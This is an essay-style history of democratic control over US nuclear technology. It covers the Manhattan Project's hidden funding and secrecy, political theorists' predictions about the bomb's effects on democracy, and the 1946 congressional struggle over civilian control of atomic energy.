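# Democratic control of nuclear technology since the Manhattan Project

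## What counts as democratic control of nuclear technology?

Democratic control of nuclear technology is the ability of citizens, through elected officials, legislatures, courts, the press and organised groups, to decide or correct what their country does with that technology, which includes both weapons and the reactors that generate electricity. The United States made the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War in the Manhattan Project, a secret Army programme, and dropped two of them on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. After the war, many scientists, writers and political theorists doubted that a democracy could own such weapons and keep democratic control of them. People still disagree about whether the United States did, partly because they mean different things by control.

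### Fission, bombs and reactors

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus. When a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus usually breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split more nuclei. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1. In a bomb, k approaches 2, so the number of fissions nearly doubles at each step. About eighty doublings, which take around a millionth of a second, split roughly a kilogram of uranium. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who directed the project, estimated in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that each bomb would have the effect of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT.

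Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. A practical uranium bomb needs fuel that is mostly uranium-235, and raising its share is called enrichment. Chemistry is almost no help, because the two kinds of uranium behave alike and differ in weight by little more than 1 per cent. At the K-25 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, engineers pumped a uranium gas through thousands of successive porous barriers, since the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. Each barrier could improve the mixture by at most 0.4 per cent. The neighbouring Y-12 plant sent charged uranium atoms through magnetic fields, which bend the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply.

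Plutonium, the other bomb material, hardly exists in nature. It forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays over several days, and producing kilograms of it requires a reactor. The physicist Enrico Fermi had the idea of combining natural uranium with a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium-235. The right arrangement holds k at 1. At Hanford, in Washington State, operators ran large reactors of this kind, then dissolved the intensely radioactive fuel by remote control and extracted the plutonium chemically. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

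Most of the money therefore went into factories. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge accounted for $1.19 billion and Hanford for $390 million, together more than four-fifths of the total. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, accounted for $74 million. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in the historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Assuming a turnover of about 17 per cent a month, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945. This estimate is rougher than the peak figure because it depends on the assumed turnover.

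Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that the same plants and knowledge can serve both weapons and civilian power. A reactor that breeds plutonium also produces heat that can generate electricity. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and a plant that has reached 5 per cent has already done more than half of the separation work needed for a bomb. A government that wants to control the weapons therefore has to control much of the civilian industry too, and a public that wants a say over power stations runs into military secrecy.

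### Control during the war

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that the federal government first funded nuclear research in February 1940, with $6,000. On 28 December 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for enriched uranium and plutonium, a commitment that eventually exceeded $2 billion. The work was fast and secret because the Allies feared that Germany might get a bomb first. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) dates the end of that fear to a 1944 intelligence mission, which found that the Germans were nowhere near having one.

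Formally, civilians were in charge throughout. Groves answered to Henry Stimson, the civilian Secretary of War, who answered to the president. But very few elected officials knew what the Army was building. Vice-President Henry Wallace sat in the small group that set policy in December 1941, as the physicist Henry Smyth records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released in August 1945. Harry Truman, who succeeded Wallace as vice-president in January 1945, got his full briefing only after Roosevelt died that April. Access to the secret depended on the president's trust rather than on the office a person held. The advice on using the bomb came from an Interim Committee of officials, scientists and an insurance executive, which Stimson appointed in May 1945 and which included no sitting member of Congress. On 1 June it recommended dropping the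 bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Congress paid for the project mostly without knowing it. At first the War Department drew on money that Congress had already voted for other purposes. By early 1944 that was no longer enough, so Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush went to the leaders of the House of Representatives. Peter Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, reproduces Groves's account of the arrangement. The department would hide its requests inside larger ones, chiefly for Army engineering and for a budget line called "Expediting Production", and tell the Speaker, Sam Rayburn, where they were. Rayburn and the two party leaders would then ask a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Pry names seven of the 531 members of Congress as knowing the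 secret, three representatives and four senators.

The journalist Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, puts the number at seven or eight. She read the floor debates on the 1944 bill, which included $800 million for the bomb, and found that nobody asked about that item. Her reporting calls for some care because the Stanford historian Barton Bernstein found errors in her *New York Times* article on the subject. He also objected that historians had long known most of it. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024) relays both criticisms with approval. But Groves's account and a War Department document from the time agree on the main facts of the funding, so those facts do not depend on her reporting.

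That document, Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (25 February 1945), is the best evidence of what happened to members who did ask. Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. Some 120,000 people worked on the project, and members heard about it from their constituents but could learn nothing official. The department had already refused to let the Senate committee on war spending, which Truman chaired before he became vice-president, visit the Hanford area. Now Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for military appropriations, said he had a duty to find out what the public's money was buying and threatened to demand an investigation. Two weeks earlier, Patterson had told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion, but had declined to answer several other questions. He proposed to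 show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being", and suggested letting four reliable members tour the two main sites. Engel and a few colleagues eventually visited Oak Ridge, after Roosevelt's death and with Truman's approval.

Pry is partly right to call it a myth that Congress played no part in the project. Seven leaders heard a substantial briefing and agreed, though they could have refused. Bush later defended the arrangement by arguing that representatives succeed by knowing whom to trust, and that members had trusted their leaders, who had trusted Stimson. Legislatures do much of their business this way. But such trust can be checked only if the other members can withdraw it, and they could not withdraw it over a programme they did not know existed, so Congress as a body never had a choice.

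The press was no better placed to scrutinise the project. Rayburn told a historian that he once caught a briefed congressman talking to a reporter, and that the story was never written after he appealed to the reporter's patriotism. According to the broadcaster WTTW, Groves brought William Laurence, a science reporter at the *New York Times*, inside the project to watch the first test and prepare articles for release after the bombing. Some information still leaked, and there were more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorised disclosures. Steven Aftergood (2014), a specialist in government secrecy, regards the project as the template for later secret programmes, with their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

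### Five tests

An elected president ordered this arrangement, but almost nobody else could object to it, so it was democratic in one sense and undemocratic in another. This is a reason to divide democratic control into five tests that a country can pass or fail separately.

1. Elected civilians command the military. They decide who holds the weapons and when anyone may use them, and officers obey.
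2. The legislature can see, fund, amend and stop nuclear programmes.
3. Courts, the press and citizens can force changes that officials would not otherwise have made.
4. Citizens know enough to judge what the government is doing in their name.
5. Elections and civil liberties survive.

The closest match to this list in the literature is a set of questions in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Slocombe 2006), a paper by a former Pentagon official. The paper separates the question of who commands the forces from what legislatures should do, how much the public should know and how far outsiders should take part in the debate. Civilian control, the subordination of the armed forces to civilian officials, covers only the first item on the list. It can exist without the others and can even conflict with them. For example, a US president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike,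 so no one else needs to consent. This puts an elected civilian above the generals but leaves out the legislature.

Legislative control takes more than a vote on the budget. In 1944 members of Congress voted for money that went to the bomb, but they could not have cut or redirected a programme that was hidden from them. By contrast, Shannon Bugos reports in *Congress Endorses New Nuclear Weapon* (2024) that Congress authorised $260 million for a nuclear-armed cruise missile for fiscal year 2024, although the Biden administration had requested nothing for it and thought it of marginal use. Even if the missile is a bad idea, the episode is evidence that the legislature had power of its own, because the tests concern who can decide rather than whether they decide well.

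Outside pressure and public knowledge are harder to score. Slocombe considers the role of courts in nuclear weapons policy "all but non-existent", so on military questions most of the pressure has to come from the press and organised citizens. Courts have more opportunity to intervene over power stations, which need sites and affect the people living nearby. Some secrecy is compatible with public knowledge. A voter can judge whether the country should have more bombs without knowing how to build one, and Slocombe accepts that governments have good reason to hide the locations and movements of weapons from thieves and attackers. It is harder to decide whether to publish facts that would help voters a great deal but also help an enemy a little, such as what a programme costs or whom it has harmed.

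The test of whether elections and liberties have survived requires evidence about causes, although it looks like the easiest to apply. A loss of liberty counts against nuclear technology only if the weapons, or the secrecy and security measures around them, helped cause it. The American government interned Japanese Americans during the years in which it built the bomb, for example, but for reasons unrelated to the bomb.

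The presidential election of November 1944 shows how tests of democratic control can give different results. Americans voted freely during the war and could have removed Roosevelt, who had ordered the bomb built, so the country met the tests of free elections and civilian command. It failed the test of public knowledge because the bomb was secret and voters could not take it into account. War partly explains the secrecy, but peacetime governments have done much the same. Slocombe found that no country had acquired nuclear weapons after a meaningful public debate, and that parliaments had barely known of the decision, in democracies as much as in dictatorships. In nearly every case, political leaders rather than soldiers had made the choice. He found that later debate about forces and strategy was much more open in the United States than in France or Israel. Observers can therefore agree on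 the facts but disagree about whether democratic control held. Those who care mainly about civilian command and free elections will tend to say that it did, while those who care mainly about what legislators and citizens knew will say that it had failed before the first bomb was dropped.

### Control within a state and between states

All five tests concern control within a state. International control, the limits that states accept on one another's weapons, is a separate matter, since a state can accept or refuse such limits whether or not it is a democracy. In 1946 the United States made two linked proposals for international control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal produced in March, rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors, on the ground that it would overwhelm the people enforcing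 it and "provide no security". It proposed instead that an international authority own the world's fissile material, from the mines onward, and release small amounts for peaceful work. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June, in the speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on possessing, making or using the weapons. American plants were still producing material for more of them at the time, as a history from Y-12 acknowledges. On 30 December the UN commission approved Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented the plan's adoption, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. Better drafting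 might not have saved it, since Soviet leaders did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Had the plan succeeded, it would have raised a question about democracy, because the international authority would have taken control of the most dangerous plants from American voters as well as American generals. By the time of the commission's vote, Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which assigned those plants to a domestic civilian commission.

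## Why did many observers expect the bomb to undermine democracy?

A government at war can claim that secrecy and concentrated power are temporary. After 1945, many observers doubted that the United States could give them up, because they thought nuclear technology had lasting features that work against self-government. The weapons put whole populations in permanent danger and cost more than any group of private citizens could pay. They depend on knowledge that governments hide and that few people understand. Reactors produce plutonium, which someone has to guard. A country might avoid the harm expected from one feature but suffer the harm expected from another, so each argument needs a separate test.

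### Permanent danger

The oldest argument predates the bomb. In *The Garrison State*, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell (1941) described a society in which soldiers, whom he called "specialists on violence", had displaced businessmen as the most powerful group. His argument started from the bomber aircraft. Most civilians had stayed safe at home in earlier wars, but air raids exposed everyone, and Lasswell thought that civilian deaths might sometimes outnumber military ones. He called this the socialisation of danger. He argued that if the danger never ends, rulers come to judge every social question by its effect on fighting strength. Factories, schools, wages and morale all become military matters, which gives the people who direct the fighting grounds for directing the rest of society.

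Officers would need new skills for this work, such as running factories, managing staff and handling public relations. Lasswell's rulers would therefore look more like managers than like the generals of the past, which makes military rule harder to recognise. His other predictions are easier to check. Plebiscites, in which people can only show unanimous support, would replace elections. The rulers would suppress rival parties and either abolish the legislature or reduce it to a short yearly meeting that approved their decisions. The government would absorb independent economic, religious and cultural associations. Everyone would have a duty to work, and the rulers would put unskilled workers and suspected opponents in labour gangs. They would also limit consumer goods to make more arms, and use war scares to keep people willing to go without.

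Lasswell called his account of the garrison state "no dogmatic forecast" and allowed that other futures might be more likely. He meant it to help researchers decide what to study first, and he hoped that friends of democracy would do what they could to delay the garrison state. But he included the United States, with Japan, Germany and Russia, among the countries where one might appear.

Lasswell returned to the idea in later essays, including "Perpetual Crisis and the Garrison-Prison State". About twenty-five years after he first raised it, he still described a movement away from the mixed elites of the nineteenth century, but now towards dominance by the military and the police together. Adding the police widens the prediction, since a government can watch and detain its citizens without putting a general in charge.

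The weak point in the argument is the step from danger to military power. Frightened citizens might instead turn to civilians who promise to keep both the enemy and the generals in check. Lasswell observed that the great powers had often given soldiers enormous authority in emergencies, but that this authority lacked the permanence and public acceptance of a garrison state. His case therefore depends on an emergency that does not end, which nuclear weapons seemed to provide. In *General Summary*, the last chapter of the official 1945 report on the bomb, Henry Smyth warned that a seemingly friendly power might destroy a country's main cities overnight. A country that faces such an attack must arm before war breaks out. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg later replied to Lasswell that American distrust of central power had kept even this danger from producing a garrison state.

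American leaders shared the fear, and some used it to argue for a more active foreign policy. The National Interest's *Foreign War Has Not Made America a Garrison State* (2021) traces it to President Woodrow Wilson, who told an audience in St Louis in 1919 that a nation under military orders could not be free. He was arguing for the League of Nations, which he hoped would make permanent mobilisation unnecessary. NSC-68, the Truman administration's 1950 strategy paper, contained a similar argument that if Soviet power grew unchecked, some Americans would seek safety in "a regimented system" that gave a huge share of the country's resources to defence. Containing the Soviet Union early was supposed to prevent that.

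In his farewell address of January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower described a different route to a militarised economy. He thought the United States needed its new permanent arms industry, but he warned that the industry and the armed forces together might gain "unwarranted influence" over government. Unlike Lasswell, who pictured officers commanding the economy, Eisenhower pictured a country where elections and legislatures survive but the people who build and operate weapons have too much say in how many it buys. The share of national output that goes to arms is evidence about both outcomes, but it doesn't establish who made the decision. That depends on whether elected officials could refuse a weapon that the services and their suppliers wanted.

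### Costly weapons

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the magazine *Tribune* on 19 October 1945, the English writer George Orwell wrote that the most urgent question was how hard the bomb was to make. He argued that, with some exceptions, ordinary people have a chance against their rulers when the best weapon of an age is cheap and simple, and despotism tends to follow when it is expensive or difficult to make. Almost any country could produce muskets, and Orwell credited them with making the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so even poor countries could fight for their independence. Tanks, battleships and bombers favoured the industrial state over its own citizens and weaker countries. Orwell counted five states that could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945.

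George Orwell inferred from President Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could afford the industrial effort needed to build the bomb. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on factories, which supports his inference. Orwell expected the few states that had the bomb to agree tacitly never to use it on one another. Each could then dominate its own people and its weaker neighbours without much fear of revolt or invasion, in a permanent state of "cold war" with the others. His political predictions drew on James Burnham's *The Managerial Revolution*, and he wrote of three great empires, each ruled by a self-elected oligarchy.

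Orwell thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock would have had the opposite effect. It might have brought back barbarism, but it might also have ended the centralised police state. Some of his contemporaries expected the bomb to equalise power, at least between countries. Robert Tucker (1988), in *The Nuclear Future*, recalls confident early forecasts that small states would gain independence from large ones once they had even a few bombs. Those forecasters assumed the weapon would spread quickly, while Orwell assumed its cost would limit it to a few states.

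Orwell's rule is about whether people can overthrow a government by force, but citizens of a democracy normally change what their government does by voting, organising, publishing and going to court, none of which requires weapons. Orwell counted battleships among the "inherently tyrannical" weapons, yet by 1945 Britain and the United States had owned them for decades and were still democracies. His argument is more plausible as a claim about how much a government depends on its citizens. A government that needs millions of willing riflemen has to care what they think, whereas one that relies on a small number of bombs mainly needs specialists and taxes.

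Orwell and Lasswell had nearly opposite expectations of how rulers would treat the population. Lasswell thought rulers would have to court it, and even reduce differences in income, because modern war depends on its labour and morale, while Orwell thought they could ignore it. Orwell's prediction is harder to check because he wrote that the oligarchies would rule "under one disguise or another", so someone determined to believe him could treat any election as the disguise. To be useful, the prediction has to be narrowed to the claim that a small group keeps control of the weapons whatever voters and legislators want.

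### Secrecy and difficult knowledge

Some of the clearest reasoning about public knowledge came from inside the Manhattan Project. In the preface to his official report, dated 1 July 1945, about two weeks before the first test, Smyth wrote that citizens bear the final responsibility for national policy and can carry out that responsibility wisely "only if they are informed". He wrote the report for scientists and engineers because he expected them, rather than the average citizen, to understand how a bomb works and explain the implications to everyone else. His plan therefore depended on the government releasing enough information to these experts and on their being free to discuss it.

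In *General Summary*, Smyth conceded that military security had given Congress and the people no chance to debate the bomb. Scientists on the project had debated it and passed their conclusions to higher authorities, but he did not consider this a substitute for public debate. He wrote that the questions were "political and social" rather than technical, and that in a free country the people's representatives had to decide them. Other scientists, uneasy about how much they alone knew, disclaimed any special authority on policy in *The Franck Report*, a memorandum of June 1945. They wrote it because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". John F. Kennedy, who was not yet a member of Congress, similarly argued in a text of October 1945, now in the JFK Library, that the few men who could build a bomb had neither the experience nor the responsibility to decide what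 to do with it.

The same volume showed how the scheme could fail. In a foreword printed with Smyth's preface, General Groves told readers not to ask anyone connected with the project for more information. Anyone who disclosed or obtained such information without permission, "by any means whatsoever", risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The scientists who were supposed to explain the bomb to the public could therefore share only what was already in the book.

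Smyth's later article, *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), explains that the officials responsible for secrecy had wanted a public report as much as those who favoured openness. Too many people knew too much for complete silence to last, and an official account would set the limit of what anyone could say. The report therefore left out facts that mattered to a bomb-maker, such as the design of the porous barriers at Oak Ridge. Smyth pointed out that voters had little need for such details. But a limit set by officials can also exclude facts that voters do need, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does. Smyth's preface states a condition for democratic control, which becomes a pessimistic forecast if one assumes that officials will go on deciding what citizens may know.

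Eight years later the political scientist Robert Dahl thought that much of this had happened. His *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (1953) introduced a collection of essays on atomic energy that he edited for an academic journal. The arms control specialist Michael Krepon quotes the introduction's main passages in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016). Dahl considered it a plain fact that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic energy policy. He did not idealise how they worked elsewhere, and wrote that in every real democracy a fairly small number of people settle most policy. He therefore had to show that atomic energy was unusual even by this modest standard.

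He gave two reasons. Secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably affected more lives than the decisions of any old-fashioned authoritarian ruler. And "secrecy or no", the choices seemed too difficult for most people to understand or control. A government can reduce secrecy by releasing documents, but if the main problem is the difficulty of the subject, this will mostly help a somewhat larger group of experts.

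Here Dahl was more pessimistic than Smyth, who believed that experts could make the political choices clear to everyone else. Smyth's view is convincing for questions such as whether to threaten cities with destruction, which depend more on moral and political judgement than on physics. It is less convincing for questions such as how much harm fallout does, because voters must rely on technical estimates from experts who may work for the agency whose programme is in dispute.

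Dahl allowed that the unusual power of a small elite might be "no more than a passing adjustment to a novel situation" by a healthy democracy. If so, one would expect control to widen as officials released information, legislators gained experience and independent experts appeared. But he suspected that atomic energy belonged to a growing class of subjects for which traditional democratic processes were unsuitable, in which case only a few people would still be making the decisions long after the novelty had worn off. Nearly thirty years later, Ira Glasser, director of the American Civil Liberties Union, still saw that class growing. He told a 1980–81 law symposium that the modern state had moved decisions about people's lives from democratic institutions to experts with "special" knowledge.

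### Rigid command

By the time Glasser spoke, other writers had begun to argue that nuclear technology needs obedience as well as secrecy. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave the most careful version of this argument in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He separated two claims that people often confuse: that a technology *requires* certain relations of power, meaning it will not work in practice without them, and that it is merely *compatible* with them. He also distinguished relations inside a technical system from relations in the society around it. A ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew without its country needing a dictator.

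Winner thought the bomb met the stricter standard, at least within the system that controls it. He argued that because the bomb is so lethal, it must be controlled by a "centralized, rigidly hierarchical chain of command" that shuts out anything unpredictable, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship. He warned that democracies had to stop the habits of nuclear command from "spilling over" into the rest of political life, but he did not claim that owning the bomb makes a whole society authoritarian.

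Winner argued that people who run large technical systems come to treat practical necessity as a reason that defeats all others. Appeals to liberty or equality then sound naive to them, because they are "no way to run a railroad". He cited a study in which American business executives were impatient with the principle of one man, one vote and saw the firm as a model for government. He admitted that such findings were far from conclusive. They also concern companies, so they are indirect evidence about how nuclear weapons affect a country.

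Even his claim about the chain of command does not settle who should be at the top, or how many people must agree before an order goes out. Soldiers who handle nuclear weapons must not act on their own initiative, but that is a good reason only for discipline below the top. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry later made the president's power to launch the centre of her case that nuclear weapons and democracy are incompatible.

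### Guarding plutonium

Russel Ayres (1975) made the fullest version of the argument about civilian reactors in a law review article, *Policing Plutonium*. He acknowledged that the private nuclear industry had existed for two decades without seriously threatening civil liberties, but he thought a proposed change in reactor fuel would make it a serious threat. In the mid-1970s, American plants left the plutonium in used fuel mixed with intensely radioactive waste, which protected it from theft because a thief would have needed massive lead containers. Under the proposal, known as plutonium recycling, plants would separate the plutonium and put it into new fuel. The plutonium would then travel between storage sites, fuel factories and power stations in a form that a few people could carry without heavy shielding.

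Ayres believed that a small group with enough stolen plutonium could build a crude bomb with a force of up to a thousand tons of TNT, or scatter the material as a poison. Bookkeeping could not rule out theft, because the rules allowed an error of 0.5 per cent in accounting for plutonium. For every tonne a plant handled, five kilograms could go missing within that margin. A patient employee might take a little at a time, so the government would have to watch people as well as material.

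The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear power and weapons production, had read a Supreme Court decision as barring background checks on plutonium workers unless Congress expressly allowed them. In 1974 Congress gave the agency the power to investigate workers' "character, associations, and loyalty". Ayres also reported that the Kerr-McGee plant in Cimarron, Oklahoma, required workers to take lie-detector tests, which asked whether they had spoken to reporters, belonged to the union, joined anti-nuclear activities or had an affair with a colleague. The company moved those who refused the test to menial jobs. Most of these questions had little obvious connection with stealing plutonium, but they could help an employer identify its critics.

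Ayres expected the pressure to spread beyond the workforce. Thieves would hide their identities, so the police would have reason to use informers and wiretaps against a wide range of suspects. After a theft, the police might want to search a whole city without the specific warrants that the Constitution normally requires, and the government might declare martial law. Judges would be afraid to block these measures, because a wrong decision could lead to thousands of deaths. The need for protection would not be temporary, since plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Yet Ayres doubted that even harsh measures that took away a good deal of freedom would reliably prevent theft, because a determined infiltrator would take care to look innocent and a trusted worker might change.

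His prediction is conditional on plutonium recycling, and he made it to persuade the government to weigh the harm to civil liberties before permitting recycling. He thought emergency powers would be much harder to resist once large amounts of plutonium were in circulation. A country that never recycles plutonium is therefore not a full test of the prediction. Even in a country that does, vetting the people who handle plutonium would be weak evidence for it, since many democracies vet people in sensitive jobs. Surveillance of political opponents or ordinary citizens would be stronger evidence.

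Others dropped Ayres's condition. The writer Robert Jungk argued in *The Nuclear State* (1977) that nuclear power in general would push even democracies towards surveillance and authoritarian rule, because every society would have to guard against its hazards. In the same year the environmentalist Denis Hayes, whom Winner quotes, wrote that safe reliance on nuclear power as the main source of energy "may be possible only in a totalitarian state". By then the warning was so common that an article in Fifth Estate's *Nukes and Civil Liberties* (1977) described a "nuclear police state" as something that critics of atomic energy frequently raised. *The Setting*, an introductory piece in the 1980–81 law symposium, added the risk of sabotage to that of theft. Damage to a power station's safety systems could contaminate a large area, so on this view even a reactor with no separated plutonium needs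 the kind of security that is "inherently hostile" to civil liberties. The prediction then applies to every country with nuclear power stations, which makes it broader and easier to test.

### Reasons for hope

The optimists argued less systematically. Winner notes that enthusiasts had described nuclear power, like the factory, the radio and the car before it, as a force for democracy and freedom. David Lilienthal, who later helped write the 1946 proposal for international control, had seen similar promise in rural electricity. Officials spoke of prosperity, but a few weeks after Hiroshima the physicist J. D. Bernal observed in *The Nation* that the public was not convinced. People knew little about how atoms behaved, he wrote, but they had "considerable experience of the behavior of men".

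The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, which recalls Bernal's essay, also describes some people's hopes for world government. Days after the bombing, the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, called for a powerful international body to control the bomb. By October 1945 the magazine considered world government unworkable for the time being, because fear of a rival state was politically stronger than the more distant fear of atomic destruction. An international authority that ended the rivalry would have removed the permanent danger on which Lasswell's argument depends.

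Smyth had the most direct reason for confidence in democracy, because he thought informing the public had worked. He later argued in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* that the official disclosure had made it possible to debate civilian control of atomic energy after the war, so that Congress could settle the matter after open argument instead of leaving it to the executive. He was judging the effects of his own report, and nobody can be sure what would have happened without it. In 1962 he still considered the information available to the public closer to the minimum necessary than to the maximum desirable.

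### Predictions to test

Some of these predictions were meant as warnings. Lasswell wanted to delay the garrison state, and Ayres wanted to stop a policy before it created pressure for emergency powers. If a country avoids what they feared, they may have been wrong about the danger, or their warnings may have helped to avert it. The predictions also differ in severity. Military rule would end democracy, while a secret elite or a poorly informed public could coexist with free elections for decades. The table therefore pairs each prediction with evidence that would support it.

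| Prediction | Expected cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Military rule (Lasswell) | Permanent danger makes every social question a military one | Officers control the weapons against civilian wishes; elections, parties and legislatures lose their power |
| A permanent secret elite (Orwell, Dahl) | Cost, secrecy and technical difficulty keep decisions in few hands | The same narrow circle decides long after 1945, and legislators, courts and voters cannot overrule it |
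| An ignorant public (Smyth, Dahl) | Officials choose what experts may explain | Citizens cannot learn about costs, risks and harms in time to act on them |
| Police measures (Ayres, Jungk, Winner) | Plutonium and reactors need constant protection | Vetting, surveillance and searches spread from nuclear workers to critics and ordinary citizens |
| A militarised economy (Lasswell, Eisenhower) | Rulers put arms before consumption, or arms makers gain influence over government | Arms take a large and lasting share of output, and elected officials cannot refuse new weapons |

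## How did civilians take over the atomic programme in 1946?

When the war ended, the Army still held the plants, laboratories and bombs, and the War Department drafted the first bill for governing them. Within a year, Congress had dropped that bill and given the programme to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). This put the plants and weapons under civilian ownership, but it was much less of a civilian victory on secrecy and on what the agency mainly produced than most accounts suggest.

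### The Army's bill

Officials began planning for peacetime control a year before the first test. Vannevar Bush and two colleagues drafted a proposal in July 1944, and in mid-1945 the Interim Committee had two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, turn it into legislation. Their draft, modelled on the Manhattan Project, provided for a commission of five civilians and four military members. The commission would have power to acquire property, run plants, conduct research and regulate every form of nuclear energy, and would handle its own security and auditing. Commissioners would serve indefinite terms, and the president would have only limited power to remove them. Royall and Marbury wanted experts to run atomic energy with as little political interference as possible.

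Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the revised bill on 3 October 1945, and President Truman urged Congress to pass it. Under the May–Johnson bill, part-time commissioners would leave daily business to a full-time administrator and a deputy, and serving military officers could hold either post. Critics expected the administrator and deputy to dominate the commission. The bill also required the administrator to keep the deputy fully informed, which made some suspect that the Army and the Navy meant to take one post each.

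May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, allowed one day of public hearings, on 9 October. General Groves, Bush and the chemist James Conant, a senior adviser to the wartime project, testified that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse. According to Atomic Archive, the physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer considered the bill acceptable, despite some misgivings.

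### The scientists' revolt

The opposition came from lower down in the project, mainly from its Chicago laboratory and Oak Ridge. Scientists including Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and Edward Condon called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Szilard and others went to Washington to lobby Congress, and May agreed to a second day of hearings, on 18 October.

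Szilard presented a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists. They argued that neither the bill's proposed commission nor its administrator would answer to anyone, including the president. The commission would also, they said, be "virtually immune from outside criticism", because its own security rules could hide the actions that critics wanted to examine. This objection had little to do with soldiers, since an all-civilian board could have hidden its mistakes in the same way.

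The scientists also had a professional interest. Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson told the committee that such a strict law would keep young people out of the field. *Introduction of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Garisto, 2021) gives the bill's maximum penalty for breaking its secrecy rules as ten years in prison, though the National WWII Museum gives five years and a fine of up to $100,000. Even Fermi, who could accept the bill, argued that scientists "cannot work for the government" unless research was free. He was describing leverage that few other citizens had, since the government wanted the scientists to keep working and could not easily replace them.

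TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported in 1945 that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. It also reported that protests had flooded May's committee and that its members had begun to overhaul the bill. In November local groups of scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. It had a small Washington office with one secretary, and only about 2,500 members even in 1948, so it needed allies. It found them in the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. Supporters also set up an Emergency Conference for the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy.

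Truman then withdrew his support for the bill, partly because of public pressure and partly on advice from inside the government. John Snyder, who directed the office that managed the return to a peacetime economy, had faulted the bill for neglecting research into peaceful uses. Meanwhile, the Michigan Republican Arthur Vandenberg had held it up in the Senate. Outsiders could now object, as they could not have in 1944. The scientists probably could not have stopped the bill alone, but without them it might well have passed before many people had read it.

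### McMahon's bill and the spy scare

Brien McMahon, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy and became its chairman. With Condon as their adviser, its members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced a replacement bill, S. 1717. It provided for five full-time commissioners and made no exception to let serving officers join them. Groves opposed the bill when hearings resumed in January. He thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small, and he objected to civilians holding the weapons. He also argued that more eminent people would serve if the work were part-time.

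On 16 February 1946 news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector in Canada, had exposed a spy ring. At a closed session of McMahon's committee, Groves named a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, who had given Soviet agents information from the bomb project. Groves may himself have leaked an earlier story about Soviet atomic spying to a Washington columnist, but Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine* presents this only as a suspicion. The same notes record that William Higinbotham, who ran the scientists' Washington office, met FBI agents every week in a coffee shop and briefed them on another advocacy group that the Bureau suspected of Communist ties. Some scientists cooperated to forestall suspicion of themselves. This was a small example, before the AEC existed, of the spread of nuclear security from workers to critics that Ayres and Jungk later predicted.

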